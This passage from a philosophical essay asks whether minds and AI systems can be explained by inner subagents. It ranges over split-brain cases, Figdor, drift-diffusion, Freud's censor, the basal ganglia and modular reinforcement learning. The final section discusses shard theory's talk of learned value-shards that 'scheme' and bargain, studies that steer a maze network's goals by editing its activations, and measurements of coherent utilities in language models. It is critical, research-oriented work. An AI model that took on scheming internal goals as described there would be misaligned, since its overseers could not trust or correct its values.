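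The second premise is weakest when a part controls some behaviour of its own. Surgeons treating epilepsy have sometimes cut the main connection between the two halves of the brain. Roger Sperry and Michael Gazzaniga explained the behaviour of such patients by saying that one hemisphere doesn't know what the other has seen. Bennett and Hacker object that the cut connection already explains why abilities that normally go together no longer do, and that attributing knowledge to a hemisphere adds nothing to the explanation. But the right hemisphere largely controls the left hand, and a patient can use that hand to pick out an object that only the right hemisphere has seen and that she can't name. Saying that this hemisphere knows what the object is helps predict what the hand will do. Bennett and Hacker could insist that the patient, rather than her hemisphere, picks out the object, but they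 would then have to explain why she also says she saw nothing.

They do allow new uses of old words. Balderas Rosas lists four ways a scientist can avoid their charge: using a word in a derived sense, extending it to similar cases, giving it an unrelated second meaning, or using it as a metaphor. Their argument therefore rules out fewer theories than it seems to. Ainslie could talk about the dieter instead of her interests. Schwartz couldn't make the same change, because he thinks the critic really has beliefs of its own.

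### Why repetition seems to explain nothing

Philosophers who require simpler parts usually worry about explanation rather than the meaning of words. The philosopher William Bechtel, whom Figdor quotes, writes that positing a part with the same abilities as the whole "clearly produces no explanatory gain". The usual comparison is with the doctor in a Molière play who says a potion puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue", meaning a power to put people to sleep.

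Sober thinks this comparison is mistaken. The doctor's explanation is true but almost uninformative, whereas the claim that an intelligent little man lives in someone's head would be very informative if it were true. The little man's seeing and the person's seeing are also two different events, and one could cause the other, so the claim does not explain a thing by itself. Explaining why some animals leave more offspring by their greater fitness would do that if "fitness" just meant leaving more offspring.

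Sober borrows another example from the philosopher Richard Rorty, who pointed out that we can explain the paths of the planets by saying that their atoms move in the same way. As with the parasite that digests its host's food, a problem arises only when we ask about a type of event rather than a particular event, or token. To learn what revolving is, we would need to know what planets and atoms have in common, and Sober suggests that we might learn this from the laws of motion.

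There may be two ways to explain an ability that a person shares with a part of her. A theorist can divide it into simpler abilities, as Dennett does, or look for a law that covers both the person and the part.

### Figdor's case for repetition

Carrie Figdor, a philosopher of cognitive science, argues that the homuncular fallacy is not a fallacy. Scientists often give good explanations in which a part does the same thing as the whole. For example, a piano string vibrates partly because its molecules vibrate, and a machine lifts boxes partly because a camshaft in its engine lifts valves. Figdor sees no reason why psychology should be an exception.

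In both examples, the shared ability explains less of what the whole does than it seems to. The molecules of a string vibrate even when the string is at rest, because they are warm. When a hammer hits the string, they swing from side to side together because the string is tight and each molecule pulls on its neighbours. The camshaft matters because the valves it lifts let air into the engine and exhaust out, and a machine with an electric motor can lift boxes without lifting any valves. The examples still show that a part can share the whole's ability without spoiling the explanation, which is all Figdor needs.

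Psychologists also apply the same model to a whole and its parts. In 1981 Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto proposed a theory of learning in which an animal predicts rewards and corrects its predictions. They meant it to apply to both the animal and the adaptive elements inside it, and suggested that groups of neurons might be such elements. Twenty years later, Roland Suri and Wolfram Schultz used the model to simulate the activity of neurons.

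A defender of Dennett could reply that the mind is a special case because it is so mysterious. We know roughly how to explain the motion of a string at every level, but saying that a part of the mind thinks only moves the mystery. Figdor accepts that there is a mystery but denies that repetition causes it. She thinks removing it requires two things, which she illustrates with rotation. The first is familiarity. People have played with spinning tops and watched ballerinas, so they have some idea of what it means for a distant planet to rotate. The second is what she calls objective constraints. The equations of angular momentum let physicists determine whether something rotates, whatever it is made of and whatever they expected.

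People already know deciding and wanting from their own lives. Figdor argues that mathematical models of behaviour are now starting to supply the objective constraints as well.

### The drift-diffusion model

Her main example is the drift-diffusion model, which the psychologist Roger Ratcliff introduced in 1978. It describes quick choices between two options, such as pressing one key if a blurred picture shows a house and another if it shows a face. Where the model of the crisps and the carrot had a separate counter for each option, this one has a single running total. Evidence for a house pushes the total up, evidence for a face pushes it down, and the person responds when it reaches an upper or a lower threshold. In its simplest form, the total x changes according to this equation:

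dx = v dt + s dW

Over a short time dt, the total drifts by v dt toward the correct answer. It also gets a random push, s dW, which is equally likely to go either way. The drift rate v is higher when the picture is clearer, and s measures how noisy the evidence is. The total starts at 0, and the thresholds are at a and −a.

If s is 1 and we measure time in seconds, the equation gives these results:

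| Picture | Drift rate v | Threshold a | Correct answers | Average time to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1.0 | 1 | 88% | 0.76 s |
| Blurred | 0.5 | 1 | 73% | 0.92 s |
| Blurred, with more caution | 0.5 | 2 | 88% | 3.05 s |

Blurring the picture makes people slower and less accurate. They can recover their accuracy by waiting for more evidence, but in this example the decision then takes more than three times as long. Real people trade speed against accuracy in the same way when experimenters tell them to be quick or careful, and this behavior is a large part of the evidence for the model.

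In 2014 Shamik DasGupta and colleagues applied the model to fruit flies. They trained the flies to choose between two concentrations of an odour, and then varied how similar the concentrations were. When the concentrations were closer, the flies accumulated evidence more slowly and made more mistakes, as the model predicted. Flies with a mutation in the FoxP gene took longer to choose but were about as accurate as other flies. Figdor considers the model an objective test of which things decide, because nobody could be sure beforehand that it would fit flies.

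Drayson (2020), in *Why I am not a Literalist*, objects that an equation can fit two things that are otherwise very different. Engineers use the equations of fluid flow to predict traffic, but traffic isn't a liquid. Drayson adds that psychologists built the drift-diffusion model on the assumption that people make decisions, so the model can't be how we know that they do. In other models of deciding, a person identifies a goal, retrieves options from memory and picks a rule for comparing them. These models don't fit flies, which Drayson counts as evidence against the claim that flies decide. Figdor thinks such models take human beings as the standard, but Drayson replies that the drift-diffusion model also started with human beings.

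Drayson's objection seems right, and the model's name suggests another example. A speck of dust in a narrow tube of water, carried by a gentle current and constantly jostled by molecules, moves according to the same equation. If both ends of the tube are farther away, the speck takes longer to get out but is more likely to leave by the downstream end. Its movement shows the same trade-off between speed and accuracy as the choices of the person with the blurred picture, but the speck doesn't decide anything. Figdor allows that if the model fitted a body of water, scientists could have good reasons to deny that the water makes decisions. But the equation could not provide those reasons. By contrast, moving as the equations of rotation require is enough for a thing to be rotating.

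Fruit flies also aren't parts of people. If they make decisions, deciding is more common than we thought, but this isn't a case of a person deciding because something inside her does. In the drift-diffusion model, a person decides because a total reaches a threshold, and neither the total nor the threshold decides anything. This account of how people choose looks much more like the kind of explanation Dennett wanted than like an alternative to it.

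### Measuring wants and bargains

Theories of inner conflict rely on parts that want things and bargain, so the question for them is whether some measure of wanting or bargaining applies to both people and their parts. Figdor (2014), in *On the proper domain of psychological predicates*, discusses preference, the closest thing to wanting. Psychologists report that four-month-old babies prefer to watch moving displays that look like a person walking. Neuroscientists report that some neurons prefer inputs whose frequency matches their own rhythm. Figdor argues that "prefer" means the same thing in both reports.

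Part of Figdor's evidence is a test for words with two meanings. Saying that a child and her computer both have a cookie stored away sounds like a pun, but saying that babies and neurons both have preferences doesn't. An anonymous reviewer objected that when an adult has a preference, an extraordinary number of other things follow, while applied to a neuron, the word is only "a colorful redescription of the observed behavior". Figdor replied that this objection assumes the point in dispute.

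The objection doesn't need that assumption. The scientists measure how much more strongly the neuron responds to one input than to others. A wine glass also responds most strongly to a sound at its own pitch, and we can explain why without mentioning wants. When a baby looks longer at a display, this is a sign that she wants to look because she will also turn her head to keep it in view. The neuron does nothing to get the frequency it "prefers". To measure wanting, scientists would have to record what something does to get a result and how it adjusts when the usual way is blocked.

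Ainslie's discount curve comes closer, because it describes what people, pigeons and rats give up to get a reward. Brain scans have even found a counterpart to the curve in areas whose activity tracks the value of delayed rewards. But this activity tracks what the reward is worth to the person, which doesn't show that the areas want anything themselves. A shop's till also tracks what customers like without wanting the goods. To show that an area has a want of its own, a researcher would need to show that it acts to get something, and that this can differ from what the person wants.

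Sutton and Barto's model measures prediction, which is only part of what wanting requires. Figdor's claims about it are also modest. According to a review of her 2018 book *Pieces of Mind* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, she argues that scientists who say neurons predict are using the word in its ordinary sense, but she leaves open whether they are right. She rejects Dennett's idea that parts have diminished versions of a person's abilities, partly because she thinks it ranks other living things below human beings. The reviewer suggests that a neuron's ability might resemble a person's without being the same ability or a lesser version of it, a possibility neither Figdor nor Dennett considers. If so, the resemblance wouldn't explain the person's ability, and a theorist would still have to describe how the two are connected.

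Bargaining is harder to measure than wanting, because things that can't bargain may reach the same result as things that can. Suppose a heater warms a room in proportion to how far it is below 22 degrees, and an equally powerful air conditioner cools it in proportion to how far it is above 18. If no heat gets in or out any other way, the room settles at 20. Two flatmates who wanted 22 and 18 might also agree on 20. But at 20 degrees both machines are still running, cancelling each other out. The flatmates would turn the machines off and share the savings, or have 22 on some days and 18 on others. A formula that predicts only the final temperature would not distinguish the flatmates from the machines.

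A useful measure would therefore have to test whether each side makes concessions that depend on what it expects the other to do in return. An experimenter could change what one side stands to gain, without changing what it is doing now, and see whether the other side changes its offer. Jørgensen and colleagues' test of group agency relies on such interventions and could in principle apply to a person's parts, but it identifies agents and does not show whether they bargain.

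### What a clever part can explain

Sober's distinction between tokens and types explains why subagents are more useful for explaining conflict than agency. The dieter's breaking her resolution is a single event, a token, so a part of her that wants cake could explain it, however clever that part is, as long as it exists.

The parts in such an explanation usually lack what it is meant to explain. The dieter is torn because one part of her wants cake and another wants something else, but the part that wants cake is not itself torn. Similarly, Wentworth's committee leaves some options unranked although each member ranks them all. Even Dennett could accept these explanations, since they explain being torn by parts that are not torn. Schwartz thinks a part can itself be divided, in which case its own parts may explain why it wavers on a particular occasion. But a theory in which the parts at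 every level were torn couldn't explain what it is to be torn.

By contrast, the question of what wanting is concerns a type. To answer it, Figdor would look for a law that identifies wanting wherever it occurs and a mechanism that produces it in each case. She asks what would be missing if, wherever a model showed that something had a mental ability, we could also explain the mechanism that produced that ability.

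Probably nothing would be missing, but this requirement brings back part of what Figdor rejects. Suppose that a person makes decisions, and so do some of the circuits in her brain and the neurons in those circuits, but the molecules in the neurons don't. The circuits needn't be any less clever than the person. But since nothing smaller than a neuron decides, an explanation of how a neuron decides has to show how molecules that don't decide make up a neuron that does. Figdor's argument removes the rule that each level must be simpler than the one above it, but the series still has to end with parts that lack the ability. She can still say that the neuron decides, because explaining how it decides doesn't show that it doesn't.

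## Whether internal bargaining needs someone in charge

Even if every part of a mind is simple enough to satisfy Dennett, the parts can still favor conflicting actions, and a person has only one body to act with. Something has to determine which part gets its way and hold the parts to whatever they agree. If this arbiter is an agent that understands both sides and chooses between them, it can already do what the theorist wanted to explain, and the regress starts again. If it is a mindless rule, such as "the strongest impulse wins", there is no regress, but it is hard to see what the parts are negotiating, since their relative strength already settles the outcome.

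### What a censor has to know

Freud's early account of repression includes an arbiter that seems to need a mind. This arbiter is a censor between unconscious wishes and consciousness that lets some wishes through and disguises or holds back others. For example, a woman who wishes her sister harm may never know it because the censor holds the wish back.

In *Being and Nothingness* (1943), Jean-Paul Sartre objected that Freud's censor can't turn a wish away without recognising it as one to turn away. He drew support from psychoanalysis itself, where patients often begin to resist just as the analyst gets close to the truth, perhaps by changing the subject or missing a session. Sartre argued that the conscious ego can't be responsible, because it doesn't know what the truth is. Nor can the wish, which has been trying to get out all along. That leaves the censor, which must know what it is hiding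 and notice that the analyst is close to finding it. He concluded that the censor is itself in "bad faith", his term for self-deception, so Freud had only moved the puzzle from the person to the censor. Du Plessis (2023), in *A Dispositional Account of Self-Deception*, summarises Sartre's charge that Freud hid a conflict between beliefs by splitting the self and adding jargon.

Sartre may go too far in saying that the censor deceives itself, since it could know the truth and hide it only from the ego. But a censor that lies so well is no easier to explain than the woman is. Boag notes that Freud himself rejected the idea of a second knower in the mind and proposed that the "same consciousness" turns to one group of ideas and then to another. His proposal leaves open what makes consciousness turn away from a painful idea.

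A filter can also block things without knowing what they are. Sotala's "confuser", for instance, was only a learned response to discomfort. So the strength of Sartre's argument depends on how resourceful the censor is. The argument is weak if the censor is just a habit of going blank, but much stronger if it invents a new distraction for each of the analyst's questions.

The philosopher Donald Davidson also divided the mind, but he tried to do it without putting a homunculus in any of the parts. He wanted to explain how people can act for a reason but against their own judgement. In his example, a man throws a branch off a park path, then starts to worry on his way home that it may still be a danger where it landed. He decides that, all things considered, going back isn't worth the trouble, but he goes back anyway and returns the branch to the path.

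The man's wish to move the dangerous branch affects him in two ways. It is a reason for going back, which he has weighed and found too weak. It also causes him to ignore his principle of doing what he thinks best, but it is not a reason to ignore it, because wanting to move a branch is no argument against that principle. Davidson pointed out that causes that are not reasons are normal between two people. If a man grows a beautiful flower to lure his neighbour into his garden, his wish causes her to come in, but her reason for coming is the flower.

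Davidson therefore proposed that one mind can contain partly separate groups of beliefs and desires. The beliefs and desires within a group support each other as reasons. A boundary lies between two mental states when one causes the other without being a reason for it. The groups can overlap, and Davidson denied that any of them needs a little agent inside it. The groups don't bargain, so they need no arbiter. But Davidson admitted that his account didn't explain why a mind divides this way or how the division leads to the action.

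*Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson against the philosopher John Heil, who thinks that weakness of will requires no division of the mind. If someone insults a student against his better judgement, his desire to do so may simply be stronger than its place in his ranking of reasons would suggest. Heil seems right that we could predict the insult from the strength of the desire alone. But Davidson uses his groups for a different purpose, to explain why the insult is irrational and not just regrettable.

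Other theorists do put a deceiver inside the person. On their view, when a drinker convinces himself that he has no problem, a protective part of him knows the truth and misleads the rest. Johnston (1988), in *Self-Deception and the Nature of Mind*, asked why the protective part would do this. If it lies for the drinker's own good, it must care about him and have a view about what he is better off believing, and the theory explains neither. Johnston instead proposed a "mental tropism", named after a plant's turning towards light. The drinker's anxious wish to have no problem tends to cause the belief that he has none. That belief serves a purpose by relieving his anxiety, although no part of him intends it to.

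Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, likewise attributes the puzzle to the assumption that deceiving oneself is like deceiving someone else. An ordinary liar disbelieves what the victim believes, but a man who talks himself into something may never have believed the opposite. These accounts explain a steady bias well, but to explain Sartre's inventive patient, they would have to add that each trick separately became a habit because it brought relief.

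### A switch in the brain

An animal can't drink and run away at the same time, so every vertebrate needs some way to settle such conflicts. Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999), in *The basal ganglia*, propose that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, do much of this. They imagine an animal that can feed, drink or escape. The brain system for each activity sends commands towards the muscles and a signal to the basal ganglia. The strength of that signal, its "salience", reflects how urgent the activity is.

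The basal ganglia keep all the commands inhibited by default. The strongest signal lifts the inhibition on its own channel, so its command gets through while the others stay blocked. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the channels also inhibit each other, as Minsky's agents do in cross-exclusion, which quickly turns a small lead into a decisive one. The winning signal then gets extra support for a while. Without that support, an animal slightly more hungry than thirsty would take one bite, become slightly more thirsty than hungry, and run back and forth between food and water.

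Redgrave and colleagues also explain why evolution might favour a central switch. If ten systems each inhibited all the others directly, the brain would need 90 connections, and an eleventh system would add 20 more. With a central switch, each system needs only one connection to it and one back, so ten systems need 20 connections and an eleventh adds two. They don't claim that all selection in the brain happens in this switch.

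Experiments on rats support the idea that the basal ganglia act as a brake. When a drug keeps the brake off one of the areas that control turning, the rat seems unable to stop itself from turning towards anything that touches its whiskers and trying to bite it. Grillner, Robertson and Stephenson-Jones (2013), in *The evolutionary origin of the vertebrate basal ganglia*, find that the structure and function of the basal ganglia have lasted through some 560 million years of vertebrate evolution.

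This arbiter needs no intelligence because the difficult comparison happens before the signals reach it. *A computational model of action selection in the basal ganglia* (2001) represents each action's claim as a single number, so the arbiter only has to find the strongest signal. Inherited circuits and learning determine the strength of each signal, so the arbiter doesn't have to judge whether escaping a hawk matters more than getting a drink.

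But nothing in the switch bargains either. If hunger stands at 7 and thirst at 6, the animal eats, and thirst gets nothing in return. *A robot model of the basal ganglia* (Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2006) describes a robot that ran on such a model. It selected actions effectively in a wide range of conditions, but when several options had high salience at once, its behaviour became partly disorganised, as an animal's can in a conflict. Two people with equally urgent needs could instead have agreed to take turns.

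### Four learners in one body

A switch that follows only the strongest signal ignores the other subagents' second choices. Another mindless rule takes them into account by adding all the subagents' preferences together. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022), in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, tested this rule in a simulated grid with four resources, each concentrated in a different place. Their agent has an internal reserve for each resource. Every reserve starts at 0.5, has an ideal level of 5, and falls by 0.004 with each step. Standing where a resource is plentiful refills the matching reserve while the other three run down, so the agent has to keep moving around. It can see only the nine squares around it.

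Dulberg and colleagues compared two kinds of agent, each with about 1.09 million adjustable numbers. One was a single neural network that learned from one overall reward for bringing the reserves closer to their ideal levels. The other had four smaller networks, or modules, each rewarded only for its own reserve. At every step, each module estimated how good each possible move would be for its reserve. The program added the four estimates for each move and chose the one with the highest total, except for an occasional random move.

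An invented example with only two modules and three moves shows how this works:

| Move | Food module | Water module | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 7 | 0 | 7 |
| Right | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Up | 5 | 4 | 9 |

The agent goes up, which is neither module's favourite. Anyone watching might think that the modules had agreed on a compromise.

The rule also gives urgent needs more weight, because each module's reward is the drop in its squared shortfall. When its reserve rises by one unit, a module that is 4 units short gains 16 − 9, or 7, while a module that is 1 unit short gains 1. The emptiest reserve therefore tends to dominate the total without anything having to judge which need is most urgent.

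Each agent had a single life of 30,000 steps. The single learner did better if it first moved largely at random for a long time, and it kept improving as the researchers extended this period towards 10,000 steps. The modular agent needed almost no such period to do at least as well as the best single learners. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that each module's influence on behaviour provides exploration for the others. When the food module's preference determines the agent's movement, the water module learns about places its own preferences would never have led to.

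At step 15,000, the researchers fixed one reserve at 20, a level the agents had never experienced. The single learner's control of its other three reserves got much worse and didn't clearly recover, whereas the modular agent coped well. The researchers had tuned an important setting to suit the single learner and then used the same setting for the modules, so the comparison was fair to the single learner. Their follow-up, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), reports the same advantages in a variety of environments and finds that modular agents kept coping as the number of needs grew. It suggests that these advantages may be why people have long described themselves as having multiple selves.

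If so, these selves add up their preferences rather than bargain. Each module's numbers describe only the prospects of its own reserve. Under the standard learning rule that Dulberg and colleagues used in 2022, a module estimates the value of a move as if it could choose all the later moves itself, so it ignores the other modules' influence. No module gives anything up in return for a concession. Modules don't exaggerate either, though a food module that gave "left" a 70 instead of a 7 would get its way. Training pushes each module to predict its own reward accurately, not to win.

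These experiments are still good evidence that several separate goals can make a simple agent more successful, even if the goals don't negotiate with each other. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that an additional learner might do better than a plain sum by adjusting the weight of each need as conditions change. This arbiter would have a goal of its own, but it wouldn't restart the regress, because it would learn by a mechanical rule.

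Negotiation is possible even with a mindless arbiter. Two people who can't agree on a film may decide to toss a coin, and they have to understand each other to decide that, even though the coin understands nothing. If a mind settles its conflicts by a mindless rule and still really bargains, the abilities needed for bargaining must belong to the parts, as in Ngo's auctions, or to the whole person at different times, as with Ainslie's dieter.

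### Why keep a promise to oneself?

Bargains also require the parties to keep them. Minsky imagined that Wrecker might wait for Builder to add one more block in return for a louder crash. But once Builder has its block, it would gain by protecting the tower instead of letting Wrecker knock it down. Two people could ask a court to enforce their agreement, but an inner court would be another arbiter. A promise to oneself looks even weaker, because whoever makes it can also release herself from it.

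Ainslie argues that no enforcer is necessary, because breaking a resolution makes a person less confident that she will keep later ones. Ngo appeals to self-trust, arguing that a part has less reason to fight for something now if it expects to get it later. Suppose an immediate crash is worth 10 to Wrecker and a louder one later is worth 14. Waiting is then the better choice if the chance that Builder will keep the bargain is above 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Wrecker could estimate that chance without understanding Builder, by keeping a running average of how often waiting has led to the louder crash.

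But this explains only why Wrecker waits. Builder also needs a reason to allow the crash. Suppose saving the tower is worth 4 to Builder today, but breaking the bargain makes it lose one extra block, worth 1, on every later day. If Builder values later days as much as today, five days of lost blocks outweigh the gain. If it discounts them on Ainslie's curve, with *k* at 1 per day, the losses take 82 days to outweigh the gain. A Builder that discounts the future this steeply will probably cheat, and Wrecker will learn not to wait.

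Self-trust seems to be largely a result of keeping bargains, so it can't explain how someone with a long record of broken promises keeps the next one. She might start with promises so small that she has little to gain by breaking them. Parts of one mind also have an advantage over business partners, because they can't avoid dealing with each other again.

Making the subagents more intelligent might not help. The forum post *Selection processes for subagents* doubts that the brain's subagents, if it has any, would form a coherent whole through contracts once they became more intelligent and better at communicating. It is unclear whether such a whole would pursue what the person would want on reflection. Wentworth and Lorell's contract shows what intelligent subagents can gain by making agreements, but they would also be better at finding loopholes.

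### Steering by a map of oneself

A later self can't deliberately keep a promise that has left no trace in memory. The philosopher Jenann Ismael thinks people's records of their own past belong to a larger model of themselves, and that this model can steer a person without being a smaller person inside her. *Saving the Baby* (Ismael 2006) starts from Dennett's comparison of the mind to a termite colony. Termites build elaborate mounds although each does only its own work and none has a plan. Dennett concluded that the self in charge of a person is a useful fiction. Ismael agrees that the brain contains no inner ruler, but thinks a ship steering by a map is a better comparison.

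The crew takes readings, and a computer uses them to mark the ship's position on a map. It compares this position with the destination, works out possible routes and issues an order, such as to head north. The crew members can be automatons that carry out orders without understanding them. They then take new readings, and the cycle repeats. The ship would steer just as well if the map were stored only in the computer's memory, with no screen for anyone to look at. The computer combines information in the map and uses it to control the ship without needing an inner viewer.

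In the termite colony, by contrast, nothing brings all the information together. The ship can adjust its course to something on the map that is far beyond the range of its instruments. A person's map also includes her thoughts, wishes and history. A ship needs only its present position, but Ismael says that a system with a record of its past can make promises, take on commitments and carry out a long plan one stage at a time. The dieter who resolved at noon to have fruit can find this resolution in her map at nine and recognise it as her own. That doesn't make her keep it. Ismael says that uniting a person's past selves takes discipline and work, but she doesn't explain where the discipline comes from.

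Ismael compares the brain's systems to the US Supreme Court to explain how many systems can yield one decision. The justices disagree, but a procedure turns their opinions into a ruling that belongs to the court, not to any one justice or to the spokesperson who reads it out. Similarly, when someone tells herself what she is going to do, the decision belongs to her and not to the brain systems that put it into words. The comparison also answers Descartes's argument, which Ismael discusses in *On Being Someone*, that the self can't be material because it has no parts, since a person with many parts can still speak with one voice.

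The comparison helps with the worry that mindless arbiters leave the person out. The philosopher Josh Mugg likens human reasoning to a DJ's work at a mixing desk. The DJ listens to the result and either accepts it or runs the process again with different settings. Mugg says this homunculus is harmless because it has only two options. In *DJ Homunculus*, Curry (2026) accepts that this avoids the regress, but objects that "if the little monsters in your mind are in control, then you aren't."

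Mugg wants to say that people are responsible for their beliefs because they control their reasoning. But on his account the DJ may be three separate mechanisms, one that reruns the process, one that changes its settings and one that brings in other beliefs. Curry argues that the more these resemble mindless cogs, the harder it is to see their combined work as the person's own choice. A single DJ could at least be how the person controls her beliefs.

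Ismael's ship example suggests that the mechanisms don't have to form one agent for this. It may be enough that they all use the same model of what the person believes and is trying to do, and that her reasoning with it guides them. Whether they do is a question for psychologists. Curry stresses that such mechanisms often work outside awareness, so people may well control only some of their beliefs in this way.

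But sharing one model may not be enough. *The Mind as an Operating System* (2026) compares the self to the software that schedules a computer's programs and resolves conflicts between them without doing their work. It warns that rules absorbed from parents or culture can take over this role and run a person's life smoothly while shutting out her feelings. She would then be coherent and feel that her decisions were her own, but she would not be governing herself. The paper counts a decision as her own only if her feelings can influence how she settles conflicts. But parents and culture shape feelings too, and it is unclear why feelings should have more authority than her other responses.

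The same difficulty arises for the ship, which has a destination before it starts to steer. The dieter's conflict is more like having two possible destinations. She can use her map to predict what the fruit and the cake would each lead to, but to choose between them she also has to give each outcome a weight. Inherited tastes and learning could set those weights, as they do for the signals in the basal ganglia. The map would then help her get what she wants, but it wouldn't explain why she wants it.

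## Whether the values AI systems learn belong to separate parts

Inherited tastes and learning may set the weights that settle a person's conflicts, but nobody can repeat a person's childhood or read every neuron in their brain. Researchers can retrain an artificial neural network on data they choose, and they can read or change its activations, the numbers that its units pass on as they process an input. This makes such networks a good place to test whether learned values belong to separate parts.

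A network might have one set of values, which a single ranking of outcomes would capture. It might have many influences, each pushing its behaviour one way in certain circumstances. Or it might contain many agents, which have their own goals and take each other into account. A theorist who calls the parts agents can predict that they will block each other or strike deals, even in situations that training never covered, but must then explain how training gave each part the ability to do so.

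### How shards come to bargain

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner's shard theory, from 2022, starts with shards, which are learned influences on decisions that are active in some contexts and not in others. CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives an example in its summary *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022). When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward centre activates, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as the idea of telling a joke. Those thoughts then come more easily in similar company.

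David Udell (2022), in *Shard Theory*, imagines a baby who moves at random until a lollipop lands on his tongue. The sugar sets off an inborn reward circuit. This circuit is too simple to recognise a lollipop, so it strengthens whatever the brain was doing in the last 30 seconds or so but not just before that. This includes a computation that made him reach for a red disc, and some random twitches. The twitches don't reliably lead to sugar, so they never get much stronger, while reaching for red discs keeps getting stronger. If crying brings lollipops into view, crying gets stronger too, and the two behaviours become linked.

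This is much like Ainslie's selection of behaviour by reward, and it doesn't require any part of the baby to understand lollipops. It also explains why a learner might end up with many values, since anything that regularly helps bring about a reward can gain a lasting influence.

Udell starts describing shards as agents when the baby grows up. He writes that large shards "can get quite smart", that we can model them as playing a "negotiation game", and that they can now "scheme at the other shards". Suppose a student turns down a prestigious law school because she fears it would make her more selfish. On Udell's account, a career in corporate law would keep rewarding her selfish shard, so her other shards veto the plan while they still can.

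Reinforcement explains why a circuit gains influence in contexts like those where it led to reward, but not how a circuit comes to represent other circuits, predict what would strengthen them and act to prevent it. Udell assumes that shards acquire these abilities as they grow and develop richer models of the world. But the student's refusal doesn't require shards with these abilities. She can use her one intelligence, as Ainslie's dieter does, to imagine herself as a selfish lawyer, and dislike what she imagines. Pope and Turner are closer to this view. They deny that shards are full subagents, and when they say that a shard "bids" for a plan, they mean only that it becomes active in a way that has tended to produce such plans.

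The difference matters for Udell's hopes for the theory. He suggests that even if training gives an AI only a few human values among many alien ones, the shards that hold the human values will bargain on our behalf once they are clever enough. An influence that merely becomes active in certain contexts can't bargain. Udell thought the theory would probably fail, and he had no good explanation of why people get better with age at learning from their mistakes. In a reply to the forum question *What should we think about shard theory in light of chain-of-thought agents?*, one commenter calls the theory incomplete rather than wrong. The commenter had doubted that a mind would remain a collection of shards for long, expecting the more agentic ones to take control eventually.

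### The cheese in the maze

Turner, with Mini, Grietzer and others, then looked inside an actual network with 3.5 million adjustable numbers (*Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, 2023). Its trainers had rewarded it for reaching a piece of cheese that was always within five squares of the maze's top right-hand corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner.

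Mini and colleagues collected about 5,000 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. The network reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of them, so always predicting "cheese" would be right that often. The researchers used three distances to predict the outcome and were right 82.4 per cent of the time. One was the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which seemed to matter even after they allowed for the number of steps. Straight-line distance would not matter to an efficient cheese-seeker once the steps were counted, so visual closeness apparently activates the network's pull towards the cheese.

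The network has 128 "channels" at its halfway point, each a 16-by-16 grid of activations that corresponds roughly to a map of the maze. The researchers found that 11 of them had high activations where the cheese was. They replaced these 11 grids with the corresponding grids from another maze. If the cheese was elsewhere in the other maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent if it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value often made the network go to the matching spot in the maze and ignore the real cheese. This didn't work for every spot, and moving the cheese itself worked better, so other circuits must track the cheese too.

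In another experiment, the researchers recorded the network's activations with and without the cheese, then subtracted the difference while the network ran. This made the network much less likely to go to the cheese, but adding the difference instead didn't make it more likely to. Adding a similar difference for the corner made the network more likely to go there, while subtracting it had no effect. When they subtracted the cheese difference and added the corner difference at the same time, the network's behaviour showed both effects.

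These results show that the pull of the cheese has a separable cause, but they don't show that the cause is a want. The 11 channels may only record where the cheese is. If someone moved the destination on the map that steers Ismael's ship, the ship would change course even though no part of it wanted anything. The study's appendix supports this reading, since subtracting the cheese difference usually had the same effect as hiding the cheese. Nothing suggests that the cheese channels are an agent either. An agent that wanted cheese might steer away from forks where the pull of the corner is usually stronger, but the researchers didn't test for that.

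A network can also have several goals without a separate part for each. *How Does an Agent with Multiple Goals Choose a Target?* summarises a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, for which a student trained a smaller network to collect a blue, a green and a red key, then a gem. Even when nothing was locked, the network went for the blue key first 93 per cent of the time. The same channels responded to all four objects, but at different levels. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the network go for the green key first in 94 per cent of trials. Activations in that layer normally rise as the network collects keys, so the change probably mimicked a later stage of the game.

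The student found no removable "green-key channel". Setting activations to zero in one region of the map kept the network out of that region, regardless of which object was there. Most of these results come from one stage of one network's training, and some of the changes pushed activations far beyond their normal range. The results still count against assuming that a goal we can name must have its own place in the network.

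### One ranking or several

Language models learn mainly by predicting text, and researchers can question them about almost anything. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, which ranged from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They put most questions ten times, swapped the order of the options, and looked for a single ranking that fitted the answers. In their formula, each outcome has an average utility μ and a spread σ, which allows for inconsistent answers:

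P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²))

Here Φ gives the share of a bell curve below a value. If x has an average of 1, y has an average of 0 and both have a spread of 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time.

The larger the model, the better such a ranking predicted choices the researchers had held back. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of outcomes formed a cycle. GPT-4o's ranking stayed much the same when the researchers translated the questions, reworded them or placed them in software logs. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that models develop coherent value systems. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted single rankings to seven newer models on four subjects, and these predicted 94.4 per cent of held-back choices on average. As its title suggests, a model may still not act on such preferences.

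A single ranking summarises many of these choices well, but a group of subagents can look like a single agent from outside, as Lee and colleagues' theory illustrates.

The method also misses one kind of division. When the choice was close, some models always answered "A", whichever outcome was listed first, and Mazeika and colleagues counted this as indifference. It could equally mean that the model leaves the two outcomes unranked. They could test this by slightly improving one outcome. An indifferent model would then prefer the improved outcome, but a model that left the two unranked, like Wentworth's pizza eater, would not.

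One of their results even fits Ainslie's account. When they offered models a choice between $1,000 now and another sum up to five years later, GPT-4o's answers followed a hyperbolic curve. But a model answering separate questions about imaginary money never lives through the delay, so unlike Ainslie's dieter, it has no earlier plan to break.

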